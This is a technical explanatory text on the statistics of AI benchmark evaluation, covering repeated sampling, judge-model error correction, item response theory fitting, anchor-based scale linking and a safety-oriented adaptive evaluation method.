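At any temperature above 0, a model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a model passes a prompt half the time. A single trial gives either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so it is a poor estimate of the pass rate. The mean of 40 trials has a standard error of 0.5/√40, or about 0.08, and will usually fall between 0.34 and 0.66. Reducing the standard error to 0.04 takes 160 trials.

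With many prompts, one reply per prompt is enough to estimate a model's average pass rate fairly well, but it doesn't show how consistent the model is on each prompt. For example, model C might pass each of 100 prompts half the time, while model D always passes 50 of them and always fails the other 50. After one run, both have a pass rate of about 50% and their rows in the matrix look much the same. After five runs, D has either zero or five passes on every prompt, while C has between one and four on about 94 of them.

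For a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, C and D pose different risks. D reliably refuses half of the requests. C will eventually help with any of them if asked repeatedly, and a person who asks twice has a three in four chance of getting help.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of a model's scores into the variance between prompts in the model's chance of passing and the average variance within a prompt from run to run. C and D both have a total variance of 0.25, all of it within prompts for C and between prompts for D. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed removes the within-prompt part from the data, but Wang calls this brittle because it works only for exactly the same model.

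How many times to run each prompt depends on the research question. With N prompts and K runs of each, the standard error of the average is √((B + W/K)/N), where B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs per prompt reduce only the W term, while more prompts reduce both terms. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems with two prompts. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Two or three runs were enough to estimate B and W, and after that, adding problems was usually more useful than adding runs.

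Wang favours repeats more because he compares pairs of models on the same prompts. This cancels out much of the variation in difficulty, and most of what remains typically comes from chance in the replies. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested separately must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeats are also more useful when the evaluator cares about particular prompts, such as a fixed list of dangerous requests, because B then no longer adds to the uncertainty.

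The response matrix should record the number of passes and the number of runs. Reducing five runs to a majority vote distorts the result, because a model that passes 80% of single runs would pass 94% of majority votes.

### Scoring by rule, classifier or judge model

The way to score a reply that takes the least computation is to search it for a string, such as the right number or the words "I can't help". This works well when the answer is short and the search rule can find it. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared such rules with GPT-5 as a judge on 95,072 replies to mathematics questions with whole-number answers. The rules could extract an answer from 74.1% of the replies, and on those they agreed with the judge 99.3% of the time. If the evaluator scores the remaining replies as failures, models that present their answers in unusual ways lose passes they may have earned.

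String matching is much worse for behaviour. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a search for set phrases labelled under 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. It also missed most of the refusals that didn't use standard wording. A judge model, which is a language model instructed to score replies, did far better. Its labels for unsafe replies agreed with a person's at a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

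A classifier, which is a model trained to assign fixed labels such as "refused" or "complied", falls between the two. It is cheaper and more consistent than a general-purpose judge. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared three alternative scoring models with the ones used in its main experiments. The alternatives agreed with the original models on 94% to 95% of refusal labels, but on only 85% to 91% of labels for whether a reply complied with a harmful request. The choice of scoring model hardly affected the paper's main result, a compliance rate that stayed between 2.0% and 2.8%. Scoring errors matter more in an IRT analysis, which uses every cell of the matrix, because errors that cancel out in an average can still make individual items look faulty.

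Judges also make systematic mistakes, and can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge marked 62.1% of GPT-4o's legal answers correct, while human raters accepted 72.0%. The judge tended to reject correct answers that lacked detail. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of plainly correct answers. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, several judges mostly missed violations, while another mostly raised false alarms. One judge's safety filter stopped it from scoring some replies, especially bad ones, and leaving those replies out of the results would make the tested models look better than they are.

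Asking the judge again reduces random errors but not consistent ones. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), verdicts at temperature 1.0 flipped between runs 13.6% of the time on average, and combining 11 verdicts cut the expected share of unreliable outcomes to about 5%. But a judge that always rejects unexpected answers will reject them in all 11 verdicts. A second judge may not catch the mistake either, since the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors.

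### Correcting a pass rate for judge error

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs in each direction, simple algebra can correct the pass rate. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of genuine passes that the judge passes, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of genuine failures that it passes by mistake. Then:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

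true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to judge models. To estimate the two error rates, people label a sample of replies that the judge has also scored.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the correction on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the true rate. The judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right option, which is harder than marking against a key. When Mistral Large judged Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics, the TPR was 0.947 and the FPR was 0.431. The judge passed 82.2% of the replies. The corrected rate is (0.822 − 0.431) / (0.947 − 0.431) = 0.391 / 0.516, or about 76%,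 which is much closer to the true 73.5% than the uncorrected score is. But the 95% interval ran from 68% to 83%, which just included the uncorrected score.

The same calculation works for behaviour. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a safety judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe replies (a TPR of 98.4%, counting "unsafe" as the positive result) and 43 of the 314 safe ones (an FPR of 13.7%). If this judge flagged 20% of another model's replies, the corrected rate would be (0.200 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137), or about 7%.

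The correction needs many human labels. If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and a model's true pass rate is 50%, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points with 100 labelled passes and 100 labelled failures, however many more replies the judge scores.

A more serious problem is that a judge's error rates can differ between models. On Fiedler's biology questions, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler then applied Qwen's error rates to both models, as an evaluator might do to save on labelling:

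| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Adjusted with human labels for each model | 80.7% | 65.8% |

Gemma was about 5 points better, but the raw scores put it 13 points behind and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. Using the judge's error rates on Gemma's replies did not fix the comparison, because TPR − FPR for Gemma was only 0.094, and dividing by that magnifies any error more than tenfold. The last row uses a different method, PPI++, which starts from the accuracy in a human-labelled sample of each model's replies and uses the judge only to adjust that figure. It got the order right but exaggerated the gap. Evaluators should therefore label some replies from every model they compare, and it is not worth correcting the scores of a judge that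 can barely tell right replies from wrong ones.

Correcting the averages also leaves the individual cells of the response matrix unchanged, so the judge's errors still affect the scale. If the 2PL chance of passing is P, the first equation gives an observed chance of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × P. This is the four-parameter curve from the search for faulty items, with c equal to the judge's FPR and d equal to its TPR. Fitting an ordinary 2PL to such data makes items look less discriminating than they are and pulls the strongest and weakest models towards the middle. An evaluator can instead fix c and d at the judge's known FPR and TPR, provided those rates are roughly the same for all models and items.

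The damage is greatest where nearly all replies are good, as with the 67 models that Spagliardi and colleagues found to be safe more than 95% of the time. If one model gave 43 unsafe replies in a thousand and another gave only one, the *SARSteer* judge would flag about 173 and 138 replies. The 43 false alarms that this judge actually raised were all clear refusals followed by harmless related text, such as an explanation of the danger. If the safer model explained its refusals more often, the extra false alarms could easily make it score worse than the other.

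## Estimating item properties and model scores

After scoring, the evaluator has a table of ones, zeros and gaps, but doesn't yet know the models' latent scores or each item's difficulty and discrimination. To fit an IRT model, the evaluator searches for the values of these unknowns that make the recorded replies most probable.

### Estimating one score by hand

The search is simplest when the items' properties are known and only one model's score is missing. Suppose three items have (a, b) values of (1, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and a model passes the first two and fails the third. For any value of θ, the 2PL formula gives the chance of each result. If local independence holds, multiplying the three chances gives the chance of the whole pattern, which statisticians call the *likelihood* of θ.

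| θ | Chance of passing item 1 | Chance of passing item 2 | Chance of failing item 3 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The likelihood peaks at about 0.52, the model's maximum-likelihood estimate. Under the 2PL, the peak is where the sum of a(x − P) over the items is zero, with x as the reply (1 or 0). Solving for this point is quicker than trying many values of θ. At θ = 0.52, the sum is (1 − 0.821) + (1 − 0.627) + 2(0 − 0.277), which is almost zero.

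The precision of the estimate depends on how much information each item provides, which is a²P(1 − P). The three items provide 0.15, 0.23 and 0.80, or 1.18 in total. The third provides two-thirds of the total because the formula squares its discrimination of 2. The standard error is 1/√1.18, or about 0.92. A 95% interval runs from roughly −1.3 to 2.3, which covers most of the models in a typical study.

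If the model had passed all three items, the likelihood would keep rising as θ rises and the estimate would be infinite. The usual remedy is a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for θ chosen before anyone sees the replies. Multiplying the likelihood by a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) gives a finite estimate of about 1.17 for three passes. For the original two passes and a fail, the same prior lowers the estimate from 0.52 to 0.27 and the standard error from 0.92 to 0.70. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score their models this way. With hundreds of items, the prior usually has little effect. The exceptions are models that pass or fail almost everything, because items far from a model's level provide little information about it.

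### Estimating models and items together

A new pool has no known difficulties, so the evaluator has to estimate everything at once. With N models and M items, the 2PL has N + 2M unknowns. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted it to the replies of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions, which means 29,084 unknowns and about 14 million replies. The quantity to maximise is the logarithm of the likelihood of the whole response matrix:

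log L = sum over all filled cells of [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Joint maximum likelihood treats the scores and the item properties alike, as fixed numbers to find. The algorithm of Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, works in alternating steps:

1. Start from rough values based on pass rates.
2. Hold the items fixed and estimate each model's score, as in the example above.
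3. Hold the scores fixed and estimate each item's slope and difficulty.
4. Rescale the results to a fixed zero point and unit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

The formula multiplies one unknown (a) by another (θ), so the likelihood can have several peaks. As Takayama and Shimizu acknowledge, an algorithm that has converged may not have found the highest one. Running it from several starting points is a quick check.

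Joint maximum likelihood also exaggerates the differences between models when there are few of them. Suppose two models attempt a very large set of items under the Rasch model, and the true gap between them is 1 logit. Items that both pass or both fail provide no information about the gap. For each remaining item, the best-fitting difficulty lies halfway between the two models' estimated scores. Because the same two replies are used to estimate both the item's difficulty and the gap, the estimated gap is 2 logits, and adding more items does not correct it. With N models the exaggeration is roughly N/(N − 1), or about 9% for 12 models.

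### Fixing the zero point and the unit

The chance of passing depends only on a(θ − b), so the replies alone cannot determine the values of a, θ and b. Adding 10 to every θ and b leaves every chance of passing unchanged, as does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. Reversing the signs of all three also leaves the fit unchanged, but it gives the strongest model the lowest score.

The evaluator has to settle these matters by convention. One common choice gives the models' scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another constrains the items instead. In some of their analyses, Takayama and Shimizu make the items' intercepts and log slopes each average zero. A third fixes the properties of reference items. The Rasch model needs only a zero point, because setting every a to 1 already fixes the unit.

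With the first choice, a model that scores 1 among small open models might score −1 among the strongest commercial ones. Discriminations can also differ between papers, because some researchers multiply a by 1.702 inside the formula, a convention from older work that used the normal curve. Takayama and Shimizu do this, so an item with a = 1 in their results would have a = 1.702 in the version used here.

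Many researchers fix the direction of the scale by requiring every slope *a* to be positive. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* does this, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) rules out negative values. This can hide wrong answer keys, because an item with a wrong key gets a slope near zero instead of a negative one and so looks uninformative. To detect these items, an evaluator can allow negative slopes and set the direction by checking that models with more passes get higher scores.

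### Marginal, Bayesian and neural estimators

Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item properties first and the models' scores afterwards. It assumes that the scores follow a distribution, usually the standard normal, and averages the likelihood of each model's replies over that distribution, which leaves only the item properties to estimate. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the current item properties to calculate how probable each score is for each model. It then re-estimates the item properties using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used marginal maximum likelihood for their eight safety benchmarks.

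The method suits examinations, where people far outnumber questions, because averaging over people's scores removes the larger set of unknowns. In an AI pool, items outnumber models, so averaging over the models' scores leaves thousands of item properties to estimate, each from a few replies.

Software can also fail on large pools. Qu and colleagues tried mirt, a standard EM program, on the replies of 2,211 models to six benchmarks. It worked on the two smallest, with 541 and 756 items, but failed to converge on the other four, which had between 1,192 and 12,032. Their method replaces the likelihood at each step with a simpler function that equals it at the current estimate and never exceeds it, which reduces the step to a least-squares problem. It ran 41 to 86 times faster than the best alternative, but estimates for an item that few models have attempted remain just as uncertain.

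A Bayesian fit puts priors on all the unknowns and estimates a range of plausible values for each. The most thorough version, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), draws thousands of random samples from the distribution that combines the priors with the data. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used MCMC to fit the Rasch model to 25 benchmarks, with a standard normal prior on every score and every difficulty. They ran four chains of samples per benchmark and checked that the chains agreed, which tests whether the sampling worked but not whether the Rasch model describes the replies well.

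Two shortcuts need less computing. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation finds only the single most probable set of values, given the replies and the priors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used it to stabilize a fit with many more items than models. Variational inference approximates the full distribution with a simpler one and seems less reliable for discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the two methods on the replies of about 100 open models to translated questions. Their difficulty estimates agreed closely under the Rasch model, but the variational estimates of discrimination collapsed under the 2PL and 3PL. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, the variational program py-irt was also much less accurate than the other methods, so they left it out of their tests on real benchmarks.

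Neural estimators replace the table of unknowns with trained networks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents PSN-IRT, a pair of linked networks that estimates a score for each model and four properties for each item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate and an upper limit. The researchers applied it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Its estimates have no error margins, which is a drawback for items with few informative replies. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds margins after training by fitting a normal distribution around the final layer's values.

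### Many items and few models

Each reply gives information about one model and one item. In a pool of 5,000 items and 100 models, each model's score therefore rests on 5,000 replies, while each item's difficulty rests on only 100. Under the Rasch model a reply provides at most 0.25 units of information, when the chance of passing is one half. The standard error of a difficulty is therefore at least 2/√N with N models, and the same formula applies to a model's score with N items:

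| Number of replies | Smallest possible standard error, in logits |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 |

Real errors are larger, because many models are far too strong or too weak for a given item.

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. Suppose a model at −1 fails an item with b = 0, and a model at 1 passes it. The likelihood of these two results is 0.53 if a = 1, and 0.91 if a = 3. It keeps rising towards 1 as a grows, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. This happens whenever every model that passes an item has a higher score than every model that fails it, and with few models, that will be true of many ordinary items by chance.

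*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that with 15 AI models as test-takers, a Rasch fit converged but a 2PL fit did not, even with a penalty that kept the discriminations (a) near 1. In the 2PL fit, the scores (θ) spread from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties (b) from −31.9 to 25.2. The fit depends only on the product a(θ − b), so with a held down, the algorithm could still make the curves steep by stretching θ and b. Adding a prior on the scores would have limited the stretching. The paper cites a conventional minimum of 200 test-takers for a stable 2PL.

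Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models, close to that minimum, and still found fits without priors unstable. They added a log-normal prior on discrimination, which makes very large values improbable, and a normal prior on each item's intercept (−ab in the notation used here). To test the effect, they split the models into two random halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second. The figures are averages over ten splits of real data:

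| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The losses without priors are a form of the winner's curse. Items reach the top of the list partly because chance raised their estimates in the first half, and that effect does not carry over. The loss is worse when items are chosen by how informative they are, because information depends on the square of the discrimination, a. Retaining 28% of the discrimination means retaining about 8% of the expected information (0.28²), and retaining 68% means retaining about 46%.

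Part of the improvement follows automatically from adding a prior. An extremely strong prior would push every discrimination to the same value, so retention would be 100% even though the fit had learned nothing about the items. The researchers report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which makes this explanation less likely. Still, the test mainly shows that priors reduce exaggeration, not whether they help pick better items. Even with priors, the top AdvBench items lost a third of their apparent discrimination.

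### How many models are enough

Researchers have reached different answers partly because they tested different things. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated response matrices under three IRT models, using item properties and distributions of model capability from six well-known benchmarks. They then checked how well four estimators recovered the known values: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and the neural pseudo-Siamese method.

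Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical estimators were sometimes too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item properties and model rankings when there were few models or their capabilities were not normally distributed. The capabilities of AI models in a set are often skewed or clustered because researchers tend to include many similar systems. The number of models alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a fit is reliable.

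Sun and colleagues concluded from real replies that 12 models were enough to estimate item difficulties stably on 21 of their 25 benchmarks. The other four benchmarks test agents, and for those they used published results from 15 to 66 models. To choose the 12, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, drew one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. The models ranged from 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, and each attempted every item between 4 and 32 times.

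To test stability, the researchers removed one AI model at a time, refitted the Rasch model, and compared the new item difficulties with the original ones. The average correlation was at least 0.972 on every benchmark, and the lowest correlation after any single removal was 0.914.

This test is easy to pass because the two fits share 11 of their 12 models. Even if every model's results were independent noise, the average over all 12 models would correlate with the average over 11 of them at √(11/12), or about 0.96. A more demanding test would compare two separate panels of 12 models. If each model's result on an item is a shared difficulty plus independent noise of equal size, the average correlation of 0.995 for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, corresponds to roughly 0.89 between separate panels. The 0.972 for logic puzzles with five objects corresponds to only about 0.37. So 12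 models look adequate for ordering the mathematics problems by difficulty, but not the puzzles.

The repeated attempts do not make up for the small panel. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same model again reduces noise in its results but does not add an independent test-taker. Eight attempts by each of 12 models estimate precisely how hard an item is for those 12, but the item might be easier or harder for another 12 because of what they learned in training.

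*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimated question difficulties separately from two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992 over all the questions. But the models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so both groups probably included adaptations of the same base models. Some of the difficulties also lie far outside the range of the models' scores. The hardest question has a difficulty of 7.12, while the strongest model has a score of 3.14. No model had close to an even chance of passing such a question, so its exact difficulty estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

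The results of Sun and colleagues are compatible with those of Jiang and colleagues. The 12-model study tested only difficulty, using the simplest IRT model and a deliberately wide spread of capabilities, and had no true values to check against. The simulations covered more complex IRT models and less favourable groups of AI models, and compared the estimates with known true values. A dozen AI models with well-spread capabilities are often enough to sort items into easy and hard under the Rasch model. Estimating a separate slope for each item takes far more models, and in the safety study even close to 200 were too few without priors.

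### When to add a guessing parameter

In the 3PL formula, c is the chance of passing by guessing alone:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c at 0.25, the chance of passing at θ = b is 62.5% instead of 50%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the curve's slope at that point as a(1 − c)/4, so a guessing rate of 0.25 also reduces the slope by a quarter.

Leaving out the guessing parameter inflates the scores of weak models. Suppose a model would pass a set of questions 20% of the time without guessing. With four options, guessing raises its pass rate to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 40%. The Rasch formula then places the model 0.41 logits below the items, when it should be 1.39 below. For a model that would pass 95% without guessing, the error is only 0.3 logits. The parameter is therefore most useful for multiple-choice items when the pool includes weak models or very hard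 questions.

Estimating a separate c for each item is difficult because only models far below the item's difficulty provide much information about it, and most pools have few such models. Sun and colleagues fixed c at the chance level for their multiple-choice benchmarks, which leaves no extra parameters to estimate. This is a sensible default if weak models choose at random, but a model that always picks option A will always pass the items where A is correct and never pass the others.

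Guessing rarely matters for items that require a written reply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 2PL with the 3PL and a four-parameter version on each of their safety benchmarks, using two standard measures that weigh fit against number of parameters. On AIC, which penalises extra parameters less, the 3PL did best on one benchmark and the four-parameter version on none. On BIC, neither larger model beat the 2PL on any benchmark.

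### Missing replies

The likelihood includes only the filled cells, so the evaluator does not have to guess the missing replies or count them as failures.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) tested this with simulated data. In one scenario, eight cybersecurity products faced six types of attack, with a third of the product-attack pairs missing. A weak product faced only easy attacks, while the best one faced mostly hard ones. The ranking by average pass rate had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while the 2PL ranking matched the true ranking perfectly. Across 150 further combinations of missing data and difficulty, the average correlation for the 2PL never fell below 0.993.

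These conditions favoured the 2PL. Kang generated the data from the same formula he later fitted, and in the cybersecurity scenario each filled cell held 500 trials, while most AI evaluations have one. The simulations support the reasoning behind how IRT handles gaps, but real results will be noisier and fit the model less closely.

Missing replies cause serious trouble in two cases, the first of which is a lack of overlap. Suppose ten models attempt only benchmark X and ten others attempt only benchmark Y. Adding 5 to every score and difficulty in the second group would not change any model's chance of passing the items it attempted, so the evaluator cannot tell from the replies which group is stronger. Software will still produce a single ranking, typically by assuming that both groups have the same average. Kang required every system to have attempted at least two items and every item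 to have replies from at least three systems, but two completely separate groups can both meet these requirements. The evaluator should check that shared items or shared models connect every part of the matrix.

A reply can also be missing because of what it contained. A model that passes 60% of 1,000 items of difficulty 0 has a latent score of 0.41. If the judge's safety filter blocks half of the 400 failures, the model appears to pass 600 of 800, or 75%, and its score rises to 1.10. Fitting only the filled cells does not correct this. Gaps that depend on an item's difficulty, or on replies already in the matrix, are much less harmful.

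### Using answer probabilities instead of passes

Pass/fail scoring discards some of the information in a model's output. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the right option of a four-option question, and another assigns 0.40 to the right option and 0.20 to each wrong one. Both choose the right answer, so both score 1, although the second is much less certain.

Takayama and Shimizu put the probability itself into the response matrix. This barely changes the calculation, since x in the expression x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P) becomes 0.95 or 0.40 instead of 1. The result is no longer a true likelihood, because the formula describes the chance of a one or a zero, not of a fraction. The estimates are still sound if the fractions average out to P, and statisticians call this method quasi-maximum likelihood. The same expression accepts ones and zeros, so models with and without available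 probabilities can share a scale.

In the researchers' simulations, adding models with answer probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with only pass-or-fail results. Adding pass-or-fail results to an already precise set of probabilities sometimes made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier results equal weight. The advantage of probabilities partly reflects the researchers' assumptions, since they generated the probabilities with less random variation than the pass-or-fail results. In practice, the size of the advantage depends on how noisy real answer probabilities are.

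*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) also uses the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options. It reports useful estimates of item properties from as few as five models, too few for pass/fail methods to remain stable. The wrong options add information because two models can fail the same question for different reasons. But item properties estimated from so few models may not suit a model trained very differently.

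Answer probabilities are not always available. Some providers do not release them, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability for the right option at the start of its reply. Probabilities and pass/fail results may also measure different things. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with passes and failures from HELM and found systematic shifts in latent scores between the two sources. The sources also used different prompts and procedures, so the type of data may not have caused the shifts. An evaluator who wants to combine the two types should first run some models both ways under the same conditions and measure the shift.

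## Calibrating scores against reference items

Two teams that each standardize scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across their own models end up with different scales. If one team's models are stronger and more varied, its zero represents a higher capability and its unit a larger difference. A score of 0.5 from one team is therefore not comparable to a 0.5 from the other until the two scales are linked.

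The choice of estimator can stretch or shrink the scale even under the Rasch model, where only the zero point should be left to agree on. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, fitted the Rasch model to the same replies by joint and by marginal maximum likelihood. The two fits ranked the items almost identically, but a difference of 1 logit between items in the marginal fit became about 0.9 logits in the joint fit on three of their four scales, and 1.08 on the other. They attribute the narrowing to a known bias of joint estimation, but that bias normally widens a scale, so the cause is unclear.

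### Three ways to connect separate calibrations

The evaluator can put all the replies into one response matrix and fit all the models and items together. This places them on the same scale, as long as shared items or shared models connect all parts of the matrix. It makes the fullest use of the data, but each new model or benchmark requires another fit, which can change published scores.

A second method is to fix the difficulties and slopes of some reference items, which test developers call anchors, at their values from the first calibration. The evaluator then scores a new model on these items with only θ unknown, which is the same calculation as estimating one score by hand. This keeps published scores unchanged, but it also preserves any errors in the anchors.

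The evaluator can also leave both calibrations unchanged and convert one scale to the other afterwards. The conversion requires only each calibration's estimates for the shared items, not the original replies, so it suits results from different organisations.

Researchers use the word "reference" for several different things, and they do different jobs:

| Reference | What stays fixed | What it is for |
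|---|---|---|
| Reference items | The items' difficulties and slopes | Placing new models on an existing scale |
| Reference models | Particular model versions and settings, and sometimes their scores | Calibrating new items, or defining the zero and the unit |
| Human reference group | A population of people and the conditions of their test | Giving the numbers a meaning, such as "one standard deviation above the average student" |

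### A worked conversion

Two scales for the same quantity should differ only in their zero point and unit, so a straight line converts one to the other:

old = A × new + B

The mean-and-spread method chooses A and B so that the anchors have the same mean and standard deviation on both scales:

A = (standard deviation of the old difficulties) / (standard deviation of the new difficulties)

B = (mean of the old difficulties) − A × (mean of the new difficulties)

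Suppose four anchors have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale and −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0 on the new one. The old values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The new values have a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.559. So A = 1.118/0.559 = 2 and B = 0.5 − 2 × (−0.75) = 2. A model with a score of 0.25 on the new scale gets 2 × 0.25 + 2 = 2.5 on the old one.

If each calibration gave its own models a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, these numbers also mean that the new group is 2 old units stronger on average and twice as spread out as the old group. Converting scores to the old scale doubles their standard errors, so a margin of 0.2 becomes 0.4, and halves the discriminations.

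Suppose the last anchor leaked into the training data of the new models. It is then as easy for them as the first anchor, so its new difficulty is −1.5 instead of 0. The new difficulties have a mean of −1.125 and a standard deviation of 0.415, which makes A about 2.70 and B about 3.53. The same model at 0.25 now converts to about 4.2. One bad anchor has raised its score by 1.7 units, although the model's other replies haven't changed.

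The leak becomes visible when the evaluator converts the anchors themselves and compares them with their old values:

| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty after the leak | Converted back to the old scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.51 | +0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.84 | +0.84 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.19 | +1.19 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.5 | −0.51 | −2.51 |

Anchor 4 has by far the largest gap. The other three alone give A = 2 and B = 2 again, and the model's score returns to 2.5. The sound anchors also have gaps, because the leaked one distorted the conversion for all of them. Removing the worst anchor and recalculating is therefore better than removing every anchor with a large gap at once.

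The means and standard deviations do not depend on which new difficulty belongs to which anchor, so shuffling the new column would give the same A and B. The method will produce a conversion even when the two sets of difficulties are unrelated, so the evaluator should always check the anchors one by one.

### Choosing, screening and replacing anchors

Four anchors are enough for an example but far too few for real use. In the simpler Rasch case, the conversion is only a shift, so if one anchor becomes 2 logits easier, every converted score moves by 0.5 logits with four anchors and by 0.05 with 40. Random error shrinks more slowly as anchors are added. If each anchor's difficulty varies randomly by about 0.3 logits between calibrations, the shift has a standard error of 0.15 logits with four anchors and 0.05 with 36. A common rule of thumb in educational testing is to use at least 20 anchors,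 or a fifth of the test if that is more.

Anchors also need to cover the range of difficulty where the evaluator expects models to fall. When the unit can differ, A is a ratio of two spreads, and anchors of nearly equal difficulty make that ratio unstable. The anchors' content should also match the pool's. If new models have improved more at mathematics than at reading, an anchor set of mathematics problems will exaggerate their overall improvement. Duplicates and variants of one problem add little. Items with an exact scoring rule are safer than items that need a judge model, since a later version of the judge may be stricter and make the anchors look harder.

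Comparing gaps works only while most of the anchors are sound. If the whole set leaks and every anchor becomes 1 logit easier for new models, no anchor stands out, and the replies look like those of models that have improved by 1 logit. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator can write fresh items, calibrate them on older reference models, and score the new models separately on the fresh items and the anchors. A model that does much better on the anchors than on the fresh items has probably seen the anchors, or something very like them. Keeping some anchors private reduces the risk of a leak.

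A leak can cause a large gap, but so can developers fixing a specific weakness, which makes the item easier for new models. The second case is an example of differential item functioning. Whatever the cause, the item no longer works as an anchor, but it can stay in the pool with a new difficulty.

Before retiring old anchors, the evaluator should run some models on both the old and new sets and calibrate the new anchors while the old ones are still reliable. Each replacement adds some error. If the errors are independent and 0.1 logits each, the scale will typically have drifted by about 0.2 logits after four replacements, so it helps to link back to the original anchors occasionally. Open-weight reference models also help, because anyone who has saved their files can run them again years later, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model.

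### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang and colleagues based Dynamic Boundary Evaluation on fixed anchors. The method searches for prompts that each model passes about half the time, since these are the most informative. The researchers made separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following constraints in instructions, and resisting sycophancy, which here means keeping to a correct answer while a user argues against it.

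Each item combines a plain request with up to three modifications meant to make it harder, such as a role-play frame, a length limit or a persuasive objection. The pool for harmful requests contained 875 plain requests and 397 modifications. The researchers generated 500 random combinations for each scale and ran them on nine reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

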